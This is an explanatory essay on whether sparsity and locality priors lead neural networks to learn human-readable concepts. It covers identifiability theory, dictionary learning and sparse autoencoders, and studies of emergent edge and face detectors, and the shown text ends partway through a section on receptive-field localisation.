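# Do sparsity and locality make neural networks learn human-readable concepts?

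## What are sparsity and locality priors, and when has a concept emerged?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. People usually don't specify what the units in the middle layers should represent, but researchers have found units in trained networks that respond to an edge at a certain angle, a particular digit, or an open bracket in computer code. One explanation is that two preferences lead networks to form such units. Sparsity is a preference for using few parts at a time, and locality is a preference for connecting only nearby parts.

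A concept is a property of the input that a person can name and recognise, such as "a digit 3 is here". A feature is any quantity that a network, or a tool for analysing networks, computes from the input, and it may not match any concept. *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (Barlow, 1961) describes certain cells in the frog's eye that respond vigorously to the kind of small moving object that makes a frog turn, hop and snap. These cells compute a useful feature, but it is hardly a human concept, because people have no category for the things a frog snaps at. A concept has emerged when a feature comes to track it even though training provided no labels for it.

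### Units, weights and priors

Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a simple function (many networks replace negative sums with zero). The result is the unit's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activation still varies with the input.

Many settings of a network's weights usually fit the same examples about equally well. A prior is a preference among these settings. The designer builds it in through the network's architecture, a penalty or a constraint. It is present before the network sees any data, and it then influences, together with the data, which settings the network learns.

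A small convolution window is a prior set by the architecture. The textbook chapter *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, in Dive into Deep Learning, derives it for a signal of eight numbers that feeds eight units. If every unit receives every number, the layer has 64 weights. If each unit receives only the number at its own position and those on either side, 22 weights remain and the other 42 are fixed at zero. A convolutional layer also makes all positions share the same weights, which leaves three to learn. For images, a 3 × 3 pixel window has nine weights, while a fully connected layer from a megapixel image to a grid of the same size would have 10¹².

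Ghodsi, in the lecture slides *Deep Learning*, calls convolution an infinitely strong prior. It fixes every weight outside the window at zero, whatever the data, whereas a weak prior spreads probability widely and yields to the evidence. A thought experiment in Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* shows what the window contributes. If the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way, so that each image looked like static, a fully connected network retrained on them would reach the same accuracy as before, because its wiring does not distinguish neighbouring pixels from distant ones.

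A penalty can measure the size of a vector by its L0, the number of nonzero entries, or its L1, the sum of their absolute values. For the vector (0, 3, 0, −1, 0.5), L0 is 3 and L1 is 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5. Halving every entry leaves L0 at 3 but cuts L1 to 2.25, so L1 depends on how large the entries are as well as how many are nonzero. Designers often penalise L1 even when they mainly want fewer nonzero entries, because L0 jumps from one whole number to the next and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow.

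Training with an L1 penalty minimises the ordinary error plus α times the L1 of the weights, where α sets the strength. In the textbook chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville work out the effect for a simplified case, in which the error is a quadratic bowl and the weights do not interact. If w* is the best value of a weight without the penalty and H is the curvature of the bowl, the best value with the penalty is

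sign(w*) · max(|w*| − α/H, 0).

With H = 1 and α = 0.5, a weight of 2 shrinks to 1.5 and a weight of 0.3 becomes exactly zero. The more common penalty on squared weights would shrink them to about 1.33 and 0.2. The L1 penalty can reduce small weights to zero because its pull doesn't weaken as they shrink, as the squared penalty's does. The same chapter explains that minimising the L1-penalised error is equivalent to finding the most probable weights under a statistical "prior", an assumption made in advance, that weights follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero.

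With a hard constraint, the designer sets the number of active units, for example 32 out of 10,000, and accepts whatever error results. On each input, the network computes all the activations, keeps the 32 largest and sets the others to zero. A penalty controls the number only indirectly, since the designer picks α and learns afterwards how many parts stay in use.

### What can be sparse and what can be local

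The data can be sparse before any network exists. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) models a scene as a long list of zeros and ones, where a one at position 42 might mean that an elephant is present. Nearly all the entries are zero, because a scene contains only a few of all possible objects. Unlike the other kinds of sparsity, which the designer chooses, this kind is a property of the world.

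Activation sparsity means that only a few units are active on any one input. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) gives the example of a brain that encodes an image of a lion with 10 neurons out of 10,000. Weight sparsity means that most connections in the network are exactly zero, whatever the input. Mechanism sparsity means that each hidden variable, a quantity behind the data that nobody observes directly, depends on or affects only a few others. For instance, a ball's next position depends on its present position and speed, but rarely on the colour of the wall.

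A network can have one kind of sparsity without the others. One with very few connections can still have every unit active on every image. Sparse data need not produce sparse activations, since a network can encode "elephant" as a pattern across hundreds of units (a distributed code) or in a single unit (a "local code", which is unrelated to locality). Networks can also represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is known as superposition. In *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), Bengio uses "sparsity" for several of these ideas: few factors matter for any given observation, features are often zero, and only a small subset of the parameters needs updating for a given input. Because these ideas share a name, it is easy to mistake an argument for one of them for an argument about another.

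Activations can also become sparse without the designer asking for sparsity. Bricken found that adding random noise to the training data made networks sparse, though the noise was still a design choice.

Dictionary learning deliberately pairs sparse data with sparse activations. It describes each data point as a sum of a few vectors from a learned list. The statistical review *Representation Learning* (2019) compares the list to a dictionary in which a few words are enough to describe each item. It also gives a version of the method that puts the L1 penalty on the activations instead of the weights. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does dictionary learning on the activations of another network.

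Locality comes in two forms. A unit may depend only on a small neighbourhood of the input, as with the convolution window, or the designer may give the units positions in space and favour short connections between them. The input window limits a unit's receptive field, which is the part and pattern of the input to which the unit responds. It is also a special case of weight sparsity in which the designer decides in advance which weights are zero. Like sparsity, locality is a reasonable assumption about the world. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and Bengio, Courville and Vincent's review *Representation Learning* (2012) lists among its general-purpose priors the assumption that observations close together in space or time tend to share the same categories.

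### Barlow's proposal

The idea that sparse activity and meaningful units are linked goes back to Horace Barlow, a British vision scientist. In 1961 he proposed that the relays along a sensory pathway recode incoming signals to use as few nerve impulses as possible on average while losing little information. In such a code, the more common an input is, the fewer impulses it produces.

Barlow's example with two input fibres, A and B, shows how reducing the number of impulses can create a new feature. With counts invented here for illustration, neither fibre fires in 900 of 1,000 moments, both fire in 70, A fires alone in 25 and B fires alone in 5. Passing the signals on unchanged takes 170 impulses. The reversible code that uses the fewest impulses assigns silence to the most common input, an impulse in both output fibres to the rarest, and a single impulse to each of the other two, for a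 total of 105. One output fibre now fires exactly when A and B differ, although no one designed it to detect differences. People might not have a name for such a feature, and Barlow predicted only that outputs might correspond to "rather complex features of the inputs". He also suggested that early stages could process small neighbouring parts of the input separately before later stages combined them, which is effectively a locality prior.

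*Single Units and Sensation* (Barlow, 1972) made the link to nameable things explicit. One of its five "dogmas" was that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with the minimum number of active neurons. Another was that each high-level neuron corresponds to a pattern of events about as complex as those that a word symbolises. As Sejnowski explains in *Horace Barlow* (2021), Barlow argued for a group of "cardinal cells", each of which stands for some combination of an object's features, rather than one "pontifical cell" per object.

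Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, later concluded that he had put too much weight on compression. A tightly compressed code typically keeps many neurons active at once, so no single cell fires for one event and only that event. This makes it hard for an animal to count how often the event happens, which it must do to learn. In the simpler of two models he cites, counting R events reliably takes about R units, whereas telling them apart takes only log₂ R. For 1,000 events, that is roughly 1,000 units against 10. He therefore favoured codes with little overlap between events that need telling apart, because they make this counting easier, whereas compression alone could just as well favour an unreadable code.

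Physiologists have since observed sparse activity across the sensory cortices of mammals (Buchan, 2019, *Stimulus selectivity and brain state underlie sparse activity in mouse*). This supports Barlow's view of how many cells fire, but leaves open whether each cell stands for something like a word. In the 1990s, experiments on natural images took up a version of that question with artificial networks.

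### Three tests of emergence

Evidence that a concept has emerged varies widely in strength. The least demanding test is whether people can describe when a unit fires. In a word-intrusion task, for example, volunteers see several words that score highly on one dimension of a language model's word vectors, plus one word that does not belong. If they can spot the intruder, the other words share something recognisable. Klindt and colleagues recount a 2015 experiment by Faruqui and co-workers in which volunteers succeeded 57% of the time with ordinary word vectors and 71% of the time with sparse versions of them. Researchers call a unit monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Descriptions do not reliably distinguish the two, because people are good at finding themes, and someone who sees only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly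 may never learn what else activates it.

Matching is more demanding because the feature must agree with a factor known to have generated the data. An experimenter who draws images with a program knows the position and colour of every shape, and can compute how closely each unit follows them without relying on human judgment. Identifiability theorems belong with this test. A problem is identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one solution, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the units. Nobody has a list of the factors behind real photographs or text. Klindt and colleagues therefore use human-interpretability scores as a stand-in, so their evidence again concerns description rather than matching. They also concede that assuming such factors exist is somewhat controversial.

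Neither test shows that the network uses the feature. To show that, a researcher has to ablate the unit (switch it off or fix it at a constant) or force it to a high value, then check that the network's behaviour changes in the way expected for that concept. Bricken reports both interventions on a feature that responds to Arabic script in a small language model. Ablating it changed the probabilities the model gave to the next piece of text, and fixing it at a high value made the model produce Arabic. The direction of the change matters because damaging almost any unit that is often active will change something. The same standard applies to a circuit, which is a set of units and connections that together carry out one behaviour. An explanation of a circuit is faithful if it describes the computation the model performs, not just one with the same output.

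Intervention is the strongest of the three tests, but it cannot replace description. If Barlow was right about the frog, switching off those cells in its eye would stop it snapping at flies, even though the cells match no everyday concept.

### Enough, needed, or only revealing

Researchers who credit sparsity and locality with producing concepts may mean any of three things. The first is that the priors are enough, so a network with them will learn features that match concepts if it has suitable unlabelled data. A sparse or local network that trains well on such data but stays unreadable counts against this. The second is that the priors are needed, so concepts do not emerge without them. A single ordinary network whose units pass the tests is a counterexample. The third is that the priors only make visible what the network had learned anyway, perhaps spread over many units, by aligning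 it with single units or by helping an analyst extract it.

To decide among these, we need to compare networks with and without the prior, and check whether the plain network already held the same information. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study that comes close, in which Murphy and co-workers made two sets of vectors from the same word statistics, one dense and one sparse with no negative entries. The two sets predicted people's behaviour and brain scans about equally well, but on a test of readability, precision was 46% for the dense vectors and 92% for the sparse ones. The dense vectors seem to have held much the same information in a form that people could not read, which fits the view that sparsity only reveals what is already there. However, the sparse vectors were also barred from having negative entries, so we cannot attribute the gain to sparsity alone.

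## Why does data alone not settle which concepts are learned, and how can sparsity settle it?

Two codes can carry the same information even if only one of them is readable, as seems to have happened with Murphy and co-workers' word vectors. To see how, suppose that two hidden units hold a code for each input and that the next layer multiplies this code by a weight matrix. If we rotate both the code and the weights by the same angle, every output stays the same.

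For example, suppose an output has weights (3, 1) on two units. An input that activates only the first unit has the code (1, 0) and gives an output of 3. Rotating by 45 degrees turns the code into (0.71, 0.71) and the weights into (1.41, 2.83), and the output is still 3, apart from rounding. If the first unit stood for "a digit 3 is here" and the second for "the pen stroke is thick", each rotated unit now responds to both properties. The original and rotated networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same prediction error, and more data cannot distinguish them.

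This rotation works exactly when a code comes out of one matrix and goes into another. It usually fails with units that replace negative sums with zero, because a rotated code usually contains negative numbers, which these units cannot output. Such units do make some axes special, but this is due to the architecture, not the data.

### What independence can and cannot settle

Statisticians met the same problem in factor analysis, which explains many measurements as weighted sums of a few hidden factors. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that the problem has no solution if the factors are independent and Gaussian (their values follow a bell curve). If the factors have equal spreads, the probability of a combination of factors depends only on its distance from the origin, so the cloud of points looks the same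 from every angle.

Independent factors that are not Gaussian have preferred axes. Mixing them generally makes them more Gaussian, so independent component analysis (ICA) searches for the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. If the observed variables are weighted sums of the factors, with as many variables as factors and no noise, ICA recovers the factors up to order, sign and scale.

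Images, however, are not weighted sums of their factors. Moving a ball across a scene, for example, does not add a fixed pattern to the pixels. If the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function, independence is not enough to identify the factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the reason to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Suppose the data are people's heights and weights, and replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100, so it is independent of height, and the two together still determine the weight. Height and percentile could be mistaken for the two hidden factors. But the same construction also works if we start from height plus weight, or from many other combinations, and compute the matching percentile. It even produces independent components when the real sources were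 not independent, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that infinitely many solutions always exist if nothing limits the mixing function. In *Publications*, Hyvärinen's description of their 1999 journal paper adds the condition that the data have no structure in time. The result treats data points as separate draws, like shuffled film frames. With the frames in order, each factor must also be independent of the other factors' past values, and these extra constraints can make the solution unique.

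Limiting the mixing function also helps. Hyvärinen and Pajunen found that if there are two factors and the mixing function preserves angles, the factors are determined up to a rotation. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead assumes that the links between factors and observations are sparse, which is a form of mechanism sparsity.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about disentanglement, the attempt to learn a code in which each unit follows one factor. They assumed two or more independent factors with a joint probability density, and placed no limit on how the factors generate the data. Infinitely many invertible maps then scramble the factors so that each new factor depends on all the old ones, yet the new factors have exactly the same distribution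 as the old. One such map extends the Gaussian rotation to factors that need not be Gaussian. It converts each factor to its percentile, converts the percentiles to Gaussian values, rotates those, and then reverses the two conversions. A generator could unscramble the new factors and produce the same images from them, so no method that uses only the images can match both sets of factors.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets with known factors, using six methods, each at six strengths and from 50 random starting points. The starting point and the settings mattered more than the method, and the researchers could not pick out the good models without access to the true factors. Every model had the same convolutional architecture, so local input windows were evidently not enough to make disentanglement reliable. The study provides little evidence about sparsity,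 because the methods mainly pushed the hidden units towards independence.

The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, whereas real data may have structure that a suitable prior can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also allows that some models may naturally learn the true factors. Learning these factors therefore requires some assumption about both the model and the data, but the theorem doesn't show that the assumption has to be sparsity.

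### How an L1 penalty can choose the axes

A small example shows how sparsity can break the tie. Take two independent sources. Each is active with probability p, and when active it is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A network can code them along their true axes or along axes turned by 45 degrees, and the next layer can undo the turn, so the prediction error is the same. The L1 of the code is different:

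| Active sources | Probability | L1 on the true axes | L1 on axes turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 |
| one | 2p(1 − p) | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| both | p² | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

When only one source is active, the penalty is higher on the turned axes because the source activates both units. When both sources are active, the penalty is lower on the turned axes because the two contributions cancel in one unit and add up in the other. Averaging over the rows gives an expected penalty of 2p on the true axes and √2(2p − p²) on the turned ones, so the true axes have the lower penalty only when p is below 2 − √2, or about 0.59. At p = 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.20 on the true axes and 0.27 on the turned ones, so minimizing it selects the sources. At p = 0.8, the values are 1.60 and 1.36, so minimizing it selects the mixtures.

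At an angle θ between 0 and 45 degrees, the expected penalty is 2p[cos θ + (1 − p) sin θ]. This rises to a single peak and then falls, so it is always lowest at one of the two ends, but training can stop at the other end. With p = 0.5, the penalty is 1.00 at the true axes (0 degrees) and 1.06 at the mixtures (45 degrees), with the peak at about 27 degrees. A network that starts beyond the peak and lowers the penalty in small steps will end on the mixtures.

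These comparisons hold the scale of the code fixed. Otherwise a network could reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking all its activations and enlarging the next layer's weights, which is why dictionary learning usually fixes the length of the dictionary vectors. A squared penalty cannot favor one set of axes over another, because the sum of the squared activations is the same at every angle, whatever the sources are.

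No penalty can identify the true axes when the sources are independent Gaussians with equal spreads, because any rotation gives independent Gaussians with the same spread. For example, two such sources with a standard deviation of 1 have an expected L1 norm of about 1.60 at every angle.

Sparsity is enough to find the axes in this example when p is low, but it isn't necessary. At p = 0.8 the sources are still independent and non-Gaussian, so ICA could recover them even though the L1 penalty selects the mixtures.

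This use of sparsity depends on linear mixing. Locatello and colleagues scramble the true factors without changing their distribution, so the expected L1 stays the same too. Their construction covers factors with the Laplace distribution, which matches the L1 penalty, but not factors that are exactly zero some of the time, since these have no density. If later layers can unscramble the code in any way, penalising its L1 need not favour the true factors. Dictionary learning avoids this problem by requiring each data point to be a weighted sum of dictionary elements.

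### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Real data may contain far more factors than a layer has units, as in superposition. Two descriptions of the same data can then use entirely different dictionaries, not just rotated versions of one. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that sparsity can still rule out all but one description.

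Sparse coding assumes that each data point is y = Aa, where the columns of A are the m dictionary vectors and the code a has at most k nonzero entries. For two different codes never to give the same data point, no vector in any set of 2k dictionary vectors can be a weighted sum of the others. If the third vector were the sum of the first two, for example, you couldn't tell from the data whether a point contained the third vector alone or the first two together. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the same condition in terms of the dictionary's "spark", the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent, which must exceed 2k. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that a sparse autoencoder can have this ambiguity, because some dictionaries could fit the data well without determining the codes uniquely.

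The samples must also cover enough combinations of dictionary vectors. If all these conditions hold, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly, with at most k nonzero entries per code, matches the original up to order and scale, and its codes match the original codes in the same way.

The case k = 2 shows why coverage matters. All samples built from vectors 1 and 2 lie in one plane through the origin, and those built from vectors 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along vector 1. Any two samples lie in some plane through the origin, so it takes a third sample in the same plane to show that they share a pair of vectors. With enough samples from every pair, the intersections give the direction of every vector in the dictionary.

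Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random samples from each possible combination of vectors are enough, with probability one. For 10 vectors used two at a time, there are 45 pairs, so 135 samples are enough. For 10,000 vectors used 32 at a time, the number is roughly 10⁹⁴, which no data set could supply. But far fewer samples may be enough. In computer experiments, dictionary learning has succeeded with fewer samples than the theorem specifies, and with somewhat inaccurate measurements.

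The theorem also doesn't establish whether training finds the solution. Dictionary learning can get stuck, as it did in the two-source example, and Hillar and Sommer give no guarantee that it converges. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) give what they believe is the first such guarantee for sparse autoencoders, but it covers only one training method and data drawn from their own statistical model. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) extend the uniqueness result to some dictionaries of other sizes, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove such features exist.

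A recovered dictionary need not look meaningful, either, so inspecting it can wrongly suggest that the method failed. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers compressed patches of photographs with a random matrix before applying dictionary learning. The learned dictionary vectors looked like noise, but when the researchers correlated the codes with the uncompressed patches, they found the same patterns that dictionary learning finds in ordinary photographs.

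### From classifiers to sparse factors

These theorems concern data that are already sparse sums. Klindt and colleagues argue that the hidden activations of trained classifiers are such sums. In their account, a classifier recovers a linear mix of the factors behind its inputs, sparse coding then separates the factors, and interpretability tests check the result. The published version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same steps.

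They illustrate the linear mix with pictures. When they added a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a pink ball, the sum was close to the activations for a picture of both. The match was better than a baseline over ten further examples, but adding the raw pixels gave no such advantage. A plain sum cannot represent everything in a scene, however. They note that adding "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same total whether the triangle or the square is blue.

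*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves the theorem behind the first step. The theorem assumes that the factors z of each input lie on a sphere, where every class has a centre v and its members scatter evenly around it in all directions. It also assumes that a function generates each input from its z and never maps two different z to the same input. There must be enough classes, well spread out, and training must reach the best possible classification loss.

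The linear result follows from the form of the log-odds between classes. If classes c and d are equally common, the log-odds between them for a given input are κ(v_c − v_d) · z, which is linear in z. Here κ measures how tightly the members of a class cluster. A perfectly trained classifier must reproduce these log-odds, and it computes its scores by multiplying the hidden code by a matrix. With enough classes, the hidden code must then be linear in z as well. The class labels help by supplying the kind of side information that Locatello and colleagues' theorem excludes. Position or size can still count as an emergent concept, because neither is labeled.

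In simulations with known factors, Reizinger and colleagues measured how much of the factors' variation a linear readout could recover. It recovered 99.8% with five factors but only 82.1% with 20, and only 65.5% when the clusters were very tight. When they replaced the assumed scatter with a Laplace distribution, the readout still recovered 85.4%, so the result does not depend entirely on the assumptions.

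The argument is weakest where it connects this theorem to sparse coding. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the first theorem assumes dense factors and as many hidden dimensions as factors, while superposition involves sparse factors and fewer dimensions than factors. Because the first theorem also assumes that factor values are scattered on a sphere, a factor is almost never exactly zero, so data that satisfy its assumptions cannot satisfy Hillar and Sommer's.

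The scatter around each centre is the same in all directions, so only the arrangement of the centres could make one axis special. If the centres are also spread evenly, as in the simulations, the problem is the same as with the Gaussian cloud, and there are no true axes for sparse coding to find. The argument works only if the factors are sparse in the world and the classifier's code stays close to linear in them even when there are more factors than dimensions. Both conditions may well hold in real networks, and the elephant pictures are modest evidence for the second, but neither follows from the theorems.

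### From generating factors to human concepts

Even a complete proof would show only that a network recovers the factors that generated the data, and people may have no names for these. Klindt and colleagues assume that the true factors are more interpretable than any mixture of them. This is plausible if the factors are elephants and balls, since a unit that responds only to elephants is easier to describe than one that responds to both. However, their tests on real data cannot check the assumption, because they use interpretability as the stand-in for the true factors. Human judgments of what belongs together also shift with context. In the paper's example of "apple", "orange" and "android", the odd one out is "android" if the theme is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems.

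Sometimes the recovered factors clearly match something people can name. Hillar and Sommer describe recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region in which individual cells respond to an animal's location. Electrodes picked up mixed signals from many cells as rats moved about. Dictionary learning separated these signals into sparse components, each tied to a particular place, and together the components covered the whole environment. The researchers could confirm the match because they could observe where the rats were. When Reizinger and colleagues tested classifiers trained on real photographs, however, they had to rely on properties marked by human annotators, which they concede are probably not the true factors.

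The same data may have more than one set of true factors. Suppose a program draws a dot whose horizontal and vertical positions are independent Gaussian values with equal spread. The dot's distance from the centre and its direction are then also independent of each other. A second program could sample distance and direction instead and produce exactly the same distribution of images. People have names for both pairs, so whether a network's units match "the factors" would depend on which program the experimenter wrote.

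## Did sparsity cause the edge detectors found in networks trained on images?

When researchers apply dictionary learning to ordinary photographs, most of the patterns it finds are short edges, each with its own angle and position. This result, from 1996, attracted attention because the patterns resemble what simple cells respond to. Simple cells are neurons in the first visual area of the cortex, and each responds to a line or edge at a particular angle in a small part of the view. Earlier learning methods had not produced a full set of such detectors.

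### Sparse codes and independent components

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a dictionary on patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. Their model approximates each patch I, of 16 × 16 pixels, as a weighted sum of learned patterns φᵢ with coefficients aᵢ. Training minimises

Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ).

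The first term sums the squared error over the pixels, so it measures how much information the code loses. The second term penalises activity, λ sets its strength, and σ is a scaling constant. With S(x) = |x|, the second term is an L1 penalty on the activations. Two other choices of S gave similar results. For each patch, the algorithm first finds the coefficients that minimise the sum of the two terms. It then adjusts the patterns slightly to lower the average of this sum over many patches.

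After about 400,000 presentations, the vast majority of the 192 patterns were small striped patches, each with one angle and one scale. Their length averaged 1.3 times their width, compared with about 2 times for simple cells. Olshausen and Field concluded that preserving information and keeping the code sparse "alone are sufficient" to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells.

Olshausen and Field also trained the same algorithm on artificial images. Each image was a sum of a few active pixels, a few gratings (stripes that cover the whole patch), or a few small striped patches. The algorithm recovered the components in each case, including the gratings, which are not local. The sparsity penalty does not itself favour small or edge-like patterns, and the algorithm learns whatever components make the data sparse. Olshausen and Field thought their main result should surprise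 nobody, because natural images contain localised, oriented structures.

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, obtained similar detectors by training filters to give independent outputs. Their version of independent component analysis (ICA) multiplies each 12 × 12 patch by a matrix of 144 filters and passes every output through an S-shaped curve. It then adjusts the filters to maximise the joint entropy of the results, which is highest when all combinations of values are equally likely. Outputs that duplicate one another lower the joint entropy, so training makes them more independent.

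Removing the correlations between pairs of outputs would not have been enough to determine the filters. The code could still be rotated, as with Gaussian factors, so many different sets of filters remove these correlations. Bell and Sejnowski compared three of these sets. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, gave waves that span the whole patch. A second method gave filters centred on single pixels. The ICA filters fell in between, and most were local and oriented.

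All three sets remove the same pairwise correlations, so the edges must come from some other property of the images. Any image is a sum of waves, and pairwise correlations depend only on how strong each wave is, not on how the waves line up. An edge is a place where waves of many frequencies line up. This is why PCA had given Olshausen and Field identical-looking patterns for photographs and for images with the same wave strengths but random alignment.

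The ICA objective contains no sparsity penalty, but its S-shaped curve suits factors that are usually near zero and occasionally large. Kurtosis measures this tendency. It is the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, the value for a Gaussian variable. The ICA outputs had an average excess kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for PCA and 4.5 for the single-pixel filters. Bell and Sejnowski noted that an ICA method without a built-in assumption of sparsity would still find mostly sparse components, which would mean the sparsity comes largely from the photographs.

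### Parts of faces, and a unit that detects faces

Non-negative matrix factorisation, introduced in 1999, produced parts of objects using a different constraint. It approximates each image as a weighted sum of basis images, and neither the weights nor the pixel values of the basis images may be negative. With 2,429 small pictures of faces and 49 basis images, the method learned mouths, noses and other facial parts. PCA gave distorted whole faces because it allows basis images to cancel one another. ICA also gave whole-face patterns, because parts of a face tend to occur together and so are not independent.

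Many entries of W and H came out as exactly zero, although the method has no sparsity penalty. Banning negative numbers can produce readable parts by itself, which supports the earlier doubt about Murphy and co-workers' word vectors, since those were both sparse and non-negative. But it doesn't always do so. Parts are harder to learn when the objects appear from very different viewpoints, and a single layer of basis images is probably too simple to handle such variation.

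*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) looked for detectors of whole objects in a much larger network, with a billion trainable weights. Training took three days on 1,000 machines and used 10 million unlabelled images of 200 × 200 pixels, each from a different YouTube video.

The network has three stages, each with the same three steps. First, each unit computes a weighted sum over an 18 × 18 pixel window, and units at different positions have their own weights. Next, each pooling unit takes the square root of the sum of squares over a 5 × 5 neighbourhood of these units. The third step evens out local differences in contrast. The local windows also served a practical purpose by reducing traffic between machines.

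The training objective is the error in reconstructing each stage's input plus 0.1 times the sum of the pooled outputs. Pooled outputs cannot be negative, so this sum is in effect an L1 penalty on groups of units. The penalty favours few active groups at once but lets units in the same group be active together, which encourages similar features to share a group.

Le and colleagues then tested every unit as a face detector on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. They scored each unit at the best of 20 thresholds. The table compares the best unit in the full network with the best units in several other conditions.

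| Condition | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Full network | 81.7% |
| Without contrast normalisation | 78.5% |
| Trained on images without detectable faces | 72.5% |
| Three-layer autoencoder, also locally connected | 72.3% |
| Same network with random weights | 67.0% |
| Answering "no face" every time | 64.8% |

Other units detected human bodies with about 77% accuracy and cat faces with about 75%. The researchers trained the network without labels but used labels to choose the best unit and its threshold. That choice explains little of the result, since the network with random weights had the same advantage. The input they computed to excite the face unit most looked like a face. They did not ablate the unit, so the evidence shows that it responds to faces but not whether the network uses it.

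The experiment shows little about which prior mattered, because Le and colleagues did not train the network without its sparsity penalty or compare local with full connections. Changing the size of the windows made only a slight difference. The autoencoder baselines show that local connections alone do not produce such a good face unit, but these baselines differed from the main network in several ways. Of the things the researchers removed one at a time, faces in the training data mattered most. Without them, the best unit did slightly worse than the best of 100,000 image patches used as simple templates, which scored 74%.

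### Local detectors without a sparsity term

If the data matter this much, local detectors may not need a sparsity preference. Ingrosso and Goldt tested this in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022). They trained an ordinary network, in which each of 100 hidden units receives every pixel, without a sparsity penalty.

They generated 28 × 28 pixel images by drawing smooth random patterns from a Gaussian distribution and passing each pixel value through a curve that flattens out at both ends. Increasing the gain pushes more pixels to the two extremes, which gives the images sharp edges. The images are translation-invariant, meaning their statistics are the same at every position. The network had to distinguish two classes of images, which differed in how far correlations between pixels extended.

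The network reached more than 98% accuracy, and about half of its hidden units became local, with large weights only in one small region. The others learned wave-like patterns across the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt measured locality with the inverse participation ratio, Σw⁴/(Σw²)², which equals 1 if a unit uses a single pixel and about 0.001 if it uses all 784 pixels equally. In further experiments, the local units together covered the input, and their weights resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

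The researchers then replaced the images with Gaussian ones, which look blurrier but have the same correlation between every pair of pixels. The network classified them almost as well, but none of its units became local. This comparison isolates the cause well because the architecture, the task and the pairwise correlations stayed the same.

In a simplified model with one neuron, two influences on the weights explain the difference. The first depends on pairwise correlations and favours waves when the data is translation-invariant. The second depends on the fourth-order cumulant, which measures correlations among four pixels that pairwise correlations don't account for, and which is zero for Gaussian data. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed the non-Gaussian part from the equations, the neuron did not become local at any gain setting.

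### Which statistic makes a unit local

Data can be non-Gaussian in many ways. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) worked out which of these ways matters for a single neuron on the same kind of task. The neuron outputs its weighted sum of the pixels, or zero if the sum is negative. The theory assumes that the data are translation-invariant, that an image and its negative are equally likely, and that distant pixels are nearly independent.

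Early in training, the weights w then change at a rate proportional to

φ(a) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w,

where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the tables of pairwise correlations in the two classes, and class 1 is the one with longer-range correlations. The vector a has one entry per pixel, which is the correlation between that pixel and the neuron's weighted sum in class 1. The second term mainly limits the overall size of the weights. Their shape depends on φ, which acts on each entry separately. For pixels with a variance of 1, expanding the formula for φ to third order gives

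φ(a) ≈ √(2/π) · (a − k·a³/6),

where k is the excess kurtosis of a single pixel's values.

If every pixel is either +1 or −1, k is −2, its lowest possible value, and the bracket becomes a + a³/3. The cubic term then adds 0.3% to the growth for a pixel with a correlation of 0.1, and 8% for one with a correlation of 0.5. The influence of regions that already affect the neuron strongly therefore grows disproportionately fast, and one region eventually dominates. If k is positive, the cubic term slows growth in the strongest regions, and the weights spread into waves.

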